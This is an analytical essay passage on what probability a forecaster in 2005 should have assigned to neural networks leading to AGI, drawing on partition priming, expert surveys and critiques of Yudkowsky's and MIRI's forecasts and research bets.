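A small change in a question's wording can change the probability people start from. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, give the example of next week's weather. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start near one half. People asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday tend to think of seven days and start near one seventh.

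Knowing something about the subject reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In one of the original experiments, published in 2003, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the question prompted them to think of success or failure, and 23% when it prompted them to think of all the applicants. Ding and Feldman repeated this and three related experiments with 603 Americans. They mostly found the same pattern, though weaker, and no consistent effect on people's choices between bets.

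Someone who asks today whether a reasonable person in 2005 should have expected neural networks to succeed is likely to start from an estimate near 50%, because the question has two possible answers. They will start much lower if they ask which of the many routes a reasonable person should have expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the way the possibilities are divided has the same effect when people give a lower and an upper figure.

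Equal shares are only a starting point. A forecaster who gives genetic algorithms the same share as neural networks is claiming that they are equally promising, and by 2005 she knew enough to question that. She can also repeat the calculation with two different lists of approaches. If she gets 23% for neural networks from one and 43% from the other, she should ask which of the implied comparisons she finds less believable, and say that her final figure depends on the answer.

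### Counting the same evidence twice

The forecaster can multiply the factors only if each one adds evidence that the others don't already cover. Suppose she halves the odds because predictions since 1958 had failed, halves them again because most machine learning researchers preferred SVMs, and halves them a third time because deep networks were hard to train. Together these multiply the odds by one eighth. With six routes and a factor of 3 for the brain, she gets 7%. But researchers preferred SVMs partly because networks were hard to train, and that was also one reason the predictions had failed. If the three facts together justify halving the odds only once, her answer is 23%.

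The same mistake can make neural networks look too good. People put them on the list of routes partly because of the brain. If a forecaster would otherwise have given them less than a sixth, her starting probability of a sixth already includes some of that evidence. The ferrets Bostrom cites, whose auditory cortex learned to respond to visual input, add new evidence about how general the brain's learning is, but they are not a second existence proof.

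The brain is also evidence for some of the rival routes. If it triples the weight of neural networks and leaves the other five routes unchanged, the probability of neural networks rises from 17% to 38%. If it also triples the weight of whole brain emulation, as it probably should, neural networks reach only 30%. A supporter of genetic algorithms can claim the same benefit because evolution produced the brain, and that would leave neural networks at 25%. The brain would then have multiplied the odds of neural networks by only 1.7, below the range of 2 to 4.

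This affects the three-route estimate more, because "minds copied from nature" is one of only two rivals there. Evidence that supports it as much as neural networks can't raise the probability of neural networks much. If evidence from the brain triples the weight of both, the odds of neural networks rise only 50%, from 1:2 to 3:4, and the top of the range falls from 67% to 43%. The forecaster can still reach 67% only if she thinks the brain was evidence for trained networks in particular.

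### A method that nobody had invented

None of the lists so far allows for an unforeseen approach. Pennachin and Goertzel did, writing that AGI might come from "methods totally unrelated" to the ones in their book, and that in ten years people would probably classify the approaches differently.

If the forecaster sets aside a quarter of her probability for such a method and divides the rest equally among her six routes, neural networks start at 12.5%, as they would with eight equally likely routes, and the range falls to 9% to 36%. If she sets aside half, they start at about 8%, and the range is 6% to 27%.

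Giving a probability of one half to an approach nobody had yet discovered was high, but not absurd in 2005. AI researchers had spent fifty years on the known approaches without getting close to general intelligence, which is some evidence that they lacked an important idea.

The probability reserved for unknown methods should cover only inventions outside all the listed families, because the claim as worded is about a whole family, including members not yet invented. The transformer did not exist in 2005, but it is a gradient-trained neural network, so its success counts for neural networks and not for the unknown method. A forecaster who treated every future invention as a rival to neural networks would have set the reserve too high and the probability for neural networks too low.

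A narrower claim, that a network design published by 2005 would be the main component of the first AGI, deserved a much lower probability. Sceptics who doubted that the small networks of the day would ever become a mind were judging this claim, while most enthusiasts meant the broader one.

### What experts said when somebody asked them

The best check on this arithmetic would be a 2005 survey of the probabilities AI researchers gave to each route. The nearest surveys came three to eight years later, and none of them collected probabilities for each route.

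In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. All but four were doing AI research, and six were doctoral students, according to *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). One question, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, was which software paradigm the first AGIs would be based on. Seven of the eight options were single techniques, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary methods and a large store of knowledge typed in by hand. The eighth was an integrative design combining several paradigms.

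*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority of its 21 respondents favoured an integrative approach. Only a few strongly supported any single technique, and probability theory had the most support of these techniques. If "a few" means two to four people, no single technique had strong support from more than about a fifth of respondents.

This result is consistent with a modest probability for neural networks, but the sample was hardly neutral. Ben Goertzel was building his own integrative system, Novamente, and attendees at such a conference were probably more likely than other AI researchers to share his outlook. An integrative design could also have a neural network as its main component, so a vote for integration wasn't necessarily a vote against neural networks.

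The Future of Humanity Institute polled the audience at its Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011 and got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain, and had people circle the most likely of three options. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose "extremely close to biology", meaning brain emulation, and 12 chose "substantially inspired by biology". The other 12 chose "completely artificial", defined on the form as human and artificial brains being related as birds are to planes.

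In total, 20 of the 32, or 63%, chose some brain-inspired method. But Sandberg and Bostrom could not distinguish the result from an even three-way split, and they warned that the audience was self-selected. The question also had no separate option for gradient-trained networks, which one person might have called inspired by biology and another might have called completely artificial because brains don't use backpropagation.

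The difference between these two polls may be an example of partition dependence. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the 2009 group strongly favoured one answer while their own was evenly divided, and that the 2009 survey listed more specific methods. A long list of narrow techniques splits the support for single methods among many options, which makes the one broad option, integration, look more popular by comparison.

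The largest of the surveys ran from November 2012 to May 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, contacted four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 answered, including 72 from the AGI conferences. The survey asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options.

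The table gives some of the results. The last column, a calculation from the full list, shows each option's share of all the ticks.

| Approach | Respondents who ticked it | Share of all ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | 10% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | 9% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | 9% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | 8% |
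| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% | 7% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | 6% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | 6% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | 4% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | 1% |

In this survey, 40% of the experts ticked neural networks, but that isn't the probability they gave them. Respondents ticked nearly five boxes each, so the percentages for all 17 options add up to about 474%. Dividing by that total gives neural networks 8%, which isn't a probability either, because it counts a person's favourite approach and fifth choice equally. The list also includes faster hardware and large datasets, which are not rivals to neural networks. Müller and Bostrom called the list an eclectic mix and thought the particular options unimportant.

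Some respondents don't seem to have read the options carefully. About 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% answered "never" when Müller and Bostrom asked by what year such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing. Most of the people who ruled out every method must have expected the machine anyway.

The answers also depended on who was asked. Brain emulation got 46% among people from the AGI conferences and 0% among the most cited authors. "Probability theory" ranked first among single techniques in 2009, but three years later almost nobody chose "Bayesian nets", a leading application of probability theory. Either the two groups disagreed or the change of label made a large difference.

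Even a perfect poll that let each person name only one favourite would not measure probabilities. If everyone gave neural networks a 40% chance and each of two rivals 30%, all of them would name neural networks, and the poll would show 100% support.

Another problem is that the answers were given after 2005. By 2009 Hinton had shown how to train deep networks, and Müller and Bostrom sent out their first questionnaires a month after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. If later news affected the answers, it probably made them more favourable to neural networks than they would have been in 2005.

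The poll closest to 2005 took place at a Dartmouth College conference in July 2006, and Müller and Bostrom published some of its results. It asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, but did not ask about routes in general. Of 110 people, 44 said it would take more than 50 years and 15 said never, which together is just over half. That was a reason to doubt any route that depended on neuroscience, such as brain emulation or copying the brain's learning rules, but not gradient-trained networks, whose designers didn't need to understand the brain.

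These surveys are too weak to narrow the 12% to 44% range, but they do make it look reasonable. In each survey, neural networks or the closest category had some support without dominating, and a third of the people in the largest survey thought the answer might be something nobody had come up with yet.

### Numbers that nobody could have defended

The extremes are easier to rule out. Starting from six equal routes and the weakest factor of 2 for the brain, giving neural networks a 1% chance in 2005 would have required evidence against them worth a factor of about 1/40. Their record would have to be forty times as likely if they were going to fail than if they were going to succeed. Read fairly, their record was too mixed to be close to that strong. Neural networks read several million cheques a day and tied with SVMs on handwritten digits, and the computers of the day were too small to test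 them on anything much harder.

Setting aside more probability for unknown methods helps him only a little. Even if he sets aside half, the lowest combination still gives 6%. An estimate below about 5% therefore needed a very strong argument that general learners could not work in principle. The brain was evidence against such an argument, since it seemed to be at least partly a general learner.

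At the other end, suppose somebody had said 90%. Starting from six routes, and allowing the most generous factor of 4 for the brain, he would still have needed neural networks' results to raise their odds by a factor of 11. Even starting from three routes, he would have needed a factor of 4.5. In 2005 those results were at best neutral, because a rival method was doing about as well on the task that suited neural networks most. So a figure above about 70% had no more support than one below 5%, even though it would look far better today.

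Machine learning in some form deserved a higher probability of leading to AGI than gradient-trained networks alone. By 2005 a figure of 50% or 60% was easy to defend, since programs that learned were replacing hand-written ones in speech recognition, translation and driving. Someone who gave machine learning as a whole only 10% would have been ignoring this, but someone who gave gradient-trained networks 10% might only have been dividing the probability among more routes.

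The Metaculus figure shows roughly how much people have learned since 2005. To move from 23% to 95%, a forecaster needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 63. Almost all of that evidence appeared over the following two decades, so a person in 2005 can't be blamed for lacking the confidence it justifies.

### Why the result can't pick a number inside the range

The success of neural networks does not by itself show that 44% was a better estimate than 12% in 2005. By the arithmetic used for Ruth and Carl, it favours 44% by nearly 4 to 1, but it also favours 99% over 44%, and nobody could have defended 99% in 2005. If neural networks had failed, the result would have favoured 12%, even though the evidence available in 2005 would have been the same.

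Many similar cases could help show which of the two estimates was more accurate. Across 25 contests between rival technologies, each at a stage comparable to AI in 2005, a forecaster who gave 12% to the technology in neural networks' position would expect it to win about three times, while one who gave it 44% would expect about eleven wins. A historian could try to assemble such a collection, but would have to decide which contests were similar enough to count and how finely to divide the competitors in each.

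## Which criticisms survive when the outcome is set aside?

The success of neural networks can't show who chose the best probability in 2005, so a critic who says that the early AI-safety thinkers reasoned badly needs other grounds. One test is whether somebody could have written the criticism at the time, from the evidence then available. "Yudkowsky was wrong about neural networks" fails, because nobody could have known it in 2007. "Yudkowsky mocks neural networks for thirty years of failure, but symbolic AI has failed for fifty" passes, because both facts were public. The test doesn't determine whether a criticism is true or important. A second check is whether the criticism would still hold if neural networks had made no progress after 2012, as a criticism of somebody's reasoning should.

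Some people who argue about Yudkowsky's record conclude that he made an avoidable error, others that nearly everyone made the same error, and others that he never staked much on the route to AGI. They mostly discuss him alone because he wrote the most scornful things about neural networks.

### An avoidable error

Alex Turner thinks Yudkowsky's posts of 2007 and 2008 show poor research taste. His first argument relies on the later success of neural networks, so it doesn't survive when the outcome is set aside. His second, that Yudkowsky had misjudged a research direction, holds up better, because someone could have argued at the time that he was judging it unfairly. Yudkowsky had written that an artificial network resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that brains might owe their abilities to natural selection rather than to being made of neurons. He was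 right that the resemblance was slight, but by then a neural network had been reading millions of cheques a day, and Hinton had shown how to train deeper ones. Those results didn't depend on any resemblance to the brain, so a sceptic who rejected the analogy still had to explain why they didn't matter.

In a comment on a 2007 post, one reader objected that neural networks were already a great success in many fields, and that the lack of human-level AI didn't count against them. The comment is undated, but it mentions nothing that happened after 2007. So a weaker form of Turner's charge survives, which is that Yudkowsky was too dismissive of neural networks. It doesn't follow that he should have expected them to win.

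AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made a broader case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). By then Yudkowsky was publicly saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel warned newcomers against adopting this estimate just because Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for so long. He argued that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

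One of his best examples doesn't involve neural networks. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for the project. According to its documentation, programmers would be able to use Flare to solve problems that were not realistically solvable in any other language. In 2005 Yudkowsky was still describing the few brilliant programmers he would need to work from a successor to the theory in his 2002 paper. A critic in 2001 could have pointed out that AI researchers had been missing such dates for forty years. That criticism would be just as strong today if neural networks had failed.

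In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement combining a few deep insights with published research to produce an AI able to rewrite its own code. Garfinkel says that the following decade's progress, which needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, counts against this scenario. This criticism depends on the outcome. He also says that Yudkowsky's reasons were weak when he gave them, which readers can check without knowing what happened next.

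Yudkowsky had argued that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look very complicated next to an operating system, and that a small change in design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. He also argued that natural selection, a simple process, had been enough to produce the human mind. Garfinkel replies that even if ten million lines of code could specify a system as capable as a person, computing power might still be the main obstacle to building one. Someone could have made that reply before deep learning succeeded. Hanson made a similar argument in the debate itself, saying that Yudkowsky underrated both computing power and accumulated knowledge. Hanson also praised Cyc, so he had the stronger argument on this point without knowing which route would succeed.

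By 2008, learning programs had been replacing hand-written ones for years. Yudkowsky could have seen this, and it should have made him doubt that a few programmers with little data would build AGI first. Garfinkel is therefore too kind when he suggests that Yudkowsky's picture reflected the AI of its day, which he describes as closer to traditional programming than to machine learning.

### Are the examples fair?

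Several readers objected that Garfinkel had listed only failures. One complained that the neutral title led readers to expect a balanced study of how far to trust Yudkowsky, but the post gave evidence for only one side. Garfinkel answered that he had chosen a bland title to keep tempers down, and that he had called the examples "cherry-picked" in a heading. In a footnote to the post, he granted that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits it. He hoped it was fair here because many people already respected Yudkowsky very highly and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successful predictions.

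That answer works for only one of Garfinkel's two conclusions. A few clear misses are enough to show that Yudkowsky's record is mixed, but not that he is overconfident in general, which depends on how many predictions he made and how sure he was of each. Six misses would be half of 12 predictions but only a tenth of 60. Garfinkel never gives the total, and he says that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He also admits that he hadn't properly read the 2002 paper.

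Another AI-safety researcher replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, and that most people with cleaner records have made no big claims. He added that hindsight bias makes it hard to see how much worse others would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but said this was no reason to adopt his probabilities. Garfinkel seems right. The reply gives a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but even the researcher who wrote it thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident.

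### An error nearly everyone shared

Gwern is milder, saying that Yudkowsky's mistake about neural networks was their timing, and that Gwern himself and almost everyone else who looked at them made the same mistake. The argument from the brain had interested Gwern in them at the time, but the results seemed astonishingly poor. As he remembers it, even Schmidhuber, who promoted his lab's work tirelessly, had nothing better to show around 2008 than a win in a contest on simple handwritten digits.

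In 2020 Gwern asked whether the doubters had been wrong for good or bad reasons. He compared them to the ancient Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Greek astronomers knew that if the Earth moved, the nearer stars should seem to shift against the more distant ones over the year. They reasoned well but reached a false conclusion, because the stars are too far away for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. Small computers may have misled AI researchers in the same way.

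This excuses the specialists more than it excuses Yudkowsky. The specialists had good practical reasons in 2005 to prefer support vector machines. Yudkowsky shared their doubts about neural networks, but he relied partly on a weaker argument, that no generic learner could be enough. The ferret and Braille experiments that Bostrom had cited in 1998 were already evidence against that argument.

The defense that nearly everyone doubted neural networks also applies only to a limited period. It is quite accurate for machine learning researchers in 2005, although Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber disagreed even then. It doesn't excuse doubts that someone still held after most of the field had changed its mind.

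### A route that was never the main bet

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI but was speaking for himself, gave a third verdict in the discussion of the institute's 2025 fundraiser. He wrote that for as long as he had known Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI. Yudkowsky had offered guesses with "a sort of casual shrug", and some had turned out wrong. Sabien thought none of this affected the argument for danger, which is that a system powerful enough to do what people want will be extremely hard to make safe, whatever its design. In his view, deep learning makes this worse because its builders understand their systems less well.

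Sabien compared the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. He thinks critics are being disingenuous when they say that Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about the moves make him a bad judge of the result.

Sabien's account is plausible for the argument about danger. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky worried about several kinds of AI, and his worry didn't depend on symbolic AI or any other single method succeeding. But Sabien's account poorly describes the institute's early work. A team that designs its own AI and sponsors a programming language for it has bet on a route, and Yudkowsky was still planning such a project in 2005. Sabien says he found the case for danger compelling in 2015, so he may be describing a later Yudkowsky accurately. "Casual shrug" also doesn't fit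 the 2008 claim that symbolic systems would fail even on a computer the size of the moon.

The chess comparison has a weakness too. People are sure that Stockfish will win because it has beaten strong players many times. No such record exists for superintelligence, so confidence about how an encounter with it would end has to come from argument. If the same person argued badly about the route, that is some reason to check his other arguments more carefully, but not to reject them, because the case for danger and the case against neural networks share few premises.

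### Certainty without probabilities

Garfinkel and Turner both object to how sure Yudkowsky sounded. Anyone could have raised this objection in 2007 and asked him to put a number on his confidence. He knew how to answer, because he was writing on the same blog that year about how evidence should change probabilities, and in 2001 he had given a range of dates for his own project.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replies that he was attacking the inference that, because the brain is a network, an artificial network would become intelligent too. The defender thinks that when Yudkowsky asked why it should, he meant only that the analogy didn't justify the belief. The inference is weak, but a weak argument can still deserve some weight. In 2005 a careful forecaster could have taken the brain as a reason to raise the odds of neural networks succeeding two to four times. Yudkowsky dismissed the analogy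 without saying how much weight it deserved, which made it easy for readers to conclude that it deserved none.

The charge therefore survives, although it applies to many people. Hardly any AI researcher in 2007 assigned a probability to a route to AGI, but most of them weren't ridiculing a route.

### Understanding intelligence before building it

In his early writings, Yudkowsky demanded that people understand how intelligence works before they try to build it. This can be read as a forecast that people who don't understand intelligence won't manage to build it, or as a safety rule that they shouldn't try.

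The forecast was open to criticism when it was made. Natural selection had produced the human mind without understanding anything, as Yudkowsky himself stressed in his debate with Hanson, and by 2005 engineers had working neural networks that nobody could properly explain. Either fact showed that people might find general intelligence by trial and error. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility in his 2006 draft, so a critic could have asked him then why he still treated understanding as the natural way to build AGI.

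The success of deep learning doesn't refute the safety rule, because someone can hold the rule and still expect neural networks to succeed. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* accepts the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for the finding that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on human insight. The essay concludes that the fastest path to powerful AI will probably go on revealing little about how the systems work, and that without some science of artificial minds, the prospects for making very capable AI safe are dim.

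Whether such a science is possible is a separate question, which people still debated in the comments on *what just happened a retrospective of ai alignment*. One sceptic thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. The retrospective's author replied that people might have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. Those examples include only successes, which weakens the reply. The author concedes that some fields have never found a simple theory, and nobody knows whether intelligence has one. Few people have looked, so the lack of a theory so far is only weak evidence that none exists.

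### Updating after 2012

It would be unfair, in either direction, to judge Yudkowsky's later opinions by what people knew in 2005. If he had started from the middle estimate of 23% for neural networks, reaching even odds would have required evidence about 3.3 times as probable if neural networks were the route to AGI as if they weren't. By the end of 2016, neural networks had won the ImageNet contest, transformed speech recognition and beaten Lee Sedol at Go. It's hard to argue that these results together were weaker evidence than that. By then, a careful person should have thought neural networks at least as likely as everything else combined.

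Some people recognised the potential of large neural networks earlier. A self-described connectionist on one forum says he changed his mind between 2010 and 2014, when he realised that the standard training method worked well in large networks. Getting stuck at a poor solution turned out to be much less of a problem in them than results from small networks had led researchers to fear. He blames others in the community for taking their beliefs about AI from old blog posts instead of new research. Gwern also says he came round early because he read the research closely and collected examples in which bigger networks did better.

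Yudkowsky made his clearest admission on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023. He said he had not thought that stacking more layers of transformers would lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected the approach to go. He said people should notice when this happens and say "oops". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

One forum writer took this as an admission that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks wouldn't work. Gwern objected that he had only doubted that deep learning would go from early successes such as AlphaGo to AGI. The words support Gwern's narrower reading, because Yudkowsky conceded how far deep learning had come but not that it would reach AGI. According to *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he apparently still doubted in 2023 that current approaches would scale to AGI, although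 he feared that the new money might pay for something that would.

Yudkowsky was not especially slow at first compared with leading laboratories. In 2020, just after GPT-3, Gwern wrote that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in scaling as OpenAI did. About two years later he reported that both had moved enormously towards scaling. So doubt about bigger transformers was ordinary in early 2020 and much harder to defend by the end of 2022. Unlike Legg, Yudkowsky didn't publish a probability each year, so it's impossible to say exactly how late he was. A forum member recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky said he "did [his] crying in 2015", and takes this to mean that he had already concluded superintelligence would arrive before anyone could make it safe. If that is right, he had revised his view of the timing long before he admitted his mistake about transformers.

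Clara Collier thinks the more serious failure is that Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong about neural networks but changed none of his other views. Her 2025 review in the magazine *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible*, discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. She gives Yudkowsky credit for the admission, and notes that mainstream researchers had doubted deep learning too. In 2006 he expected people to design an AI by hand, and he argued that its values would shift disastrously as it improved itself. In the new book, he and Soares say that engineers grow AIs instead of designing them, and use this as evidence that the AIs' values will be alien. Collier finds it suspicious that he reached the same conclusion from such different premises, and she calls both men "persistently unable to update their priors".

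*Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title) agreed with Collier that details matter but found her review disappointing. Sabien said Collier got basic facts about the book wrong.

Someone can take new evidence into account and still reach the same conclusion. Two different arguments can both support it well, and a person who thinks every route to AGI is dangerous will still think so when one of them succeeds. But if he thinks some routes are worse than others, his confidence should change. Yudkowsky's confidence rose, as we would expect from his old worry about opaque networks. He was close to certain of catastrophe by 2022, up from around 50% in the early 2010s, though the earlier figure comes from his memory.

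Knowing what evidence would have reassured Yudkowsky would help to settle Collier's charge. She suggests one candidate, that today's most capable models learn from text people wrote, which she thinks may give them human values and ways of thinking. Sabien replies that the book's online supplement had already dealt with the point. He adds that the events of the past ten years have, on the whole, strengthened the case for concern, but he doesn't say which ones weakened it. Collier's charge is much stronger against that failure to name contrary evidence than against Yudkowsky's view of neural networks, which did change, though late.

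### When a bet should differ from a forecast

A person can work on one route to AGI without thinking it the most likely, though critics often assume otherwise. A research bet is a judgment about where effort would do the most good, which depends on how much the effort could achieve as well as on how likely the route is.

Suppose a safety researcher in 2005 gives neural networks a 30% chance of being the route to AGI. She thinks work on their safety has only a 2% chance of helping, because existing networks are tiny and the ones that lead to AGI will be very different. She gives a 10% chance to a design that people understand mathematically. If AGI comes from that design, she thinks early theory has a 30% chance of making it safe.

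| Route | Chance of being the route | Chance that early work helps if it is | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| A design that people understand | 10% | 30% | 3% |

She should work on the less likely route, because her effort is five times as likely to help there. Even if neural networks had a 44% chance of being the route to AGI, the highest estimate someone could have defended in 2005, the chance that they were the route and that her work on them helped would be only about 0.9%. At the original 30%, early work on neural networks would need a 10% chance of helping, instead of 2%, to make the two bets equal.

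So a critic can show that she underrated neural networks without showing that she chose the wrong work. The connectionist who blamed old blog posts rejects this kind of defence, saying it hardly matters that other approaches looked safer "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". He is replacing the 10% in the table with zero, which does make the second bet worthless. People can say this with some confidence now, but in 2005 nobody had good grounds for ruling out every understandable design.

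The calculation has its own weakness, because nobody can check the numbers in the third column. Someone who enjoys mathematics can easily persuade himself that theory has a 30% chance of helping. MIRI's field is agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they should reason. One researcher whose result became the basis of a well-known paper in that field works on it because he loves it, and he commented on the retrospective that it has little connection to the AIs people are building now.

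His comment doesn't show that the bet was bad, since the table already allows a 90% chance that AGI comes by a different route from the theory's. A fairer question is whether the theory had got far enough to make AGI safe if it had come by the theory's route. Sabien rates the agent foundations work a clear success at the time, because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. That influence falls far short of making a machine safe, so 30% looks generous.

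### Too little spread across routes

Even if theory was the best single bet, putting all the effort into it may have been a mistake. The first person to study a neglected subject often learns more than the twentieth person on a crowded one. Suppose AGI had a 10% chance of coming by the route that theory addressed and a 30% chance of coming from neural networks. Suppose also that moving a tenth of the effort from theory to neural networks would have cut theory's chance of helping on its own route from 30% to 29%. The overall loss is 10% of one percentage point, or 0.1 percentage points. The move is worthwhile if the transferred effort has more than about a 1 in 300 chance of helping if AGI comes from neural networks.

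A critic could have made this argument in 2005, when no route to AGI deserved much more than an even chance. The argument is weaker against an institute with only a few people, where a tenth of the effort is less than one person's work.

In 2020 a forum member imagined a small organisation that tried, around 2010, to make scaled-up versions of that year's best AI safe. Much of its work would have produced nothing useful. But early results might have attracted talent and money, which the organisation could have moved to deep learning once that began to outperform other methods. The organisation might equally have been widely ridiculed by 2015 and destroyed the field. Another member suggested that it could have built datasets and public rankings like ImageNet, which stay useful when methods change. These benefits suggest that 2% was too low for early work on neural networks, although both writers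 already knew which method had succeeded.

Concentrating on theory also hurt relations with machine learning researchers. One forum member said that MIRI's attitude had repelled them for years, and that many of them had to explain that they didn't share its contempt for experiments before they could discuss safety at all. This harm was visible early, and it didn't depend on which route led to AGI first.

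### What they argued at the time

The distinction between a forecast and a bet is a good defence of the people who chose theory only if they relied on it at the time. Yudkowsky did not rely on it in 1998 or 2002, when he argued that people would succeed in building a mind through understanding. He was therefore working on the route he expected to succeed, and the project of 2001 to 2005 makes sense only on that assumption.

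By 2008, his warnings about methods that nobody understood together amounted to a different argument for working on something other than the leading methods. But he didn't say that neural networks might well come first and that he could do more good elsewhere.

The institute also kept hoping to build the first AGI itself. The forum writer Wei Dai, commenting on the retrospective, says that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. He believes it still meant to do so in 2016, because he remembers no clear retraction and a former employee told him that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. The recruiting claim is second-hand, and the retrospective's author suspects Wei Dai of exaggerating. The author also argues that the plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to work out the theory and researchers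 who got stuck there would have done little harm. A critic in 2013 could have recognised this merit. But a team that hopes to build the first AGI from its own theory must think that theory has a fair chance of producing AGI before other approaches do.

In a 2020 discussion of GPT-3, one forum member stated the argument from the table more openly, in a list of reasons why a researcher might still avoid working on the safety of existing methods. The first reason was that such work might be so hopeless that it made sense to prepare for a world in which AGI took much longer, even if it was probably coming soon. This clearly separates the bet from the forecast, but neural networks were already ahead of other approaches by then. A similar statement by Yudkowsky from before 2012 would be much better evidence, but Sabien's reply doesn't cite one.
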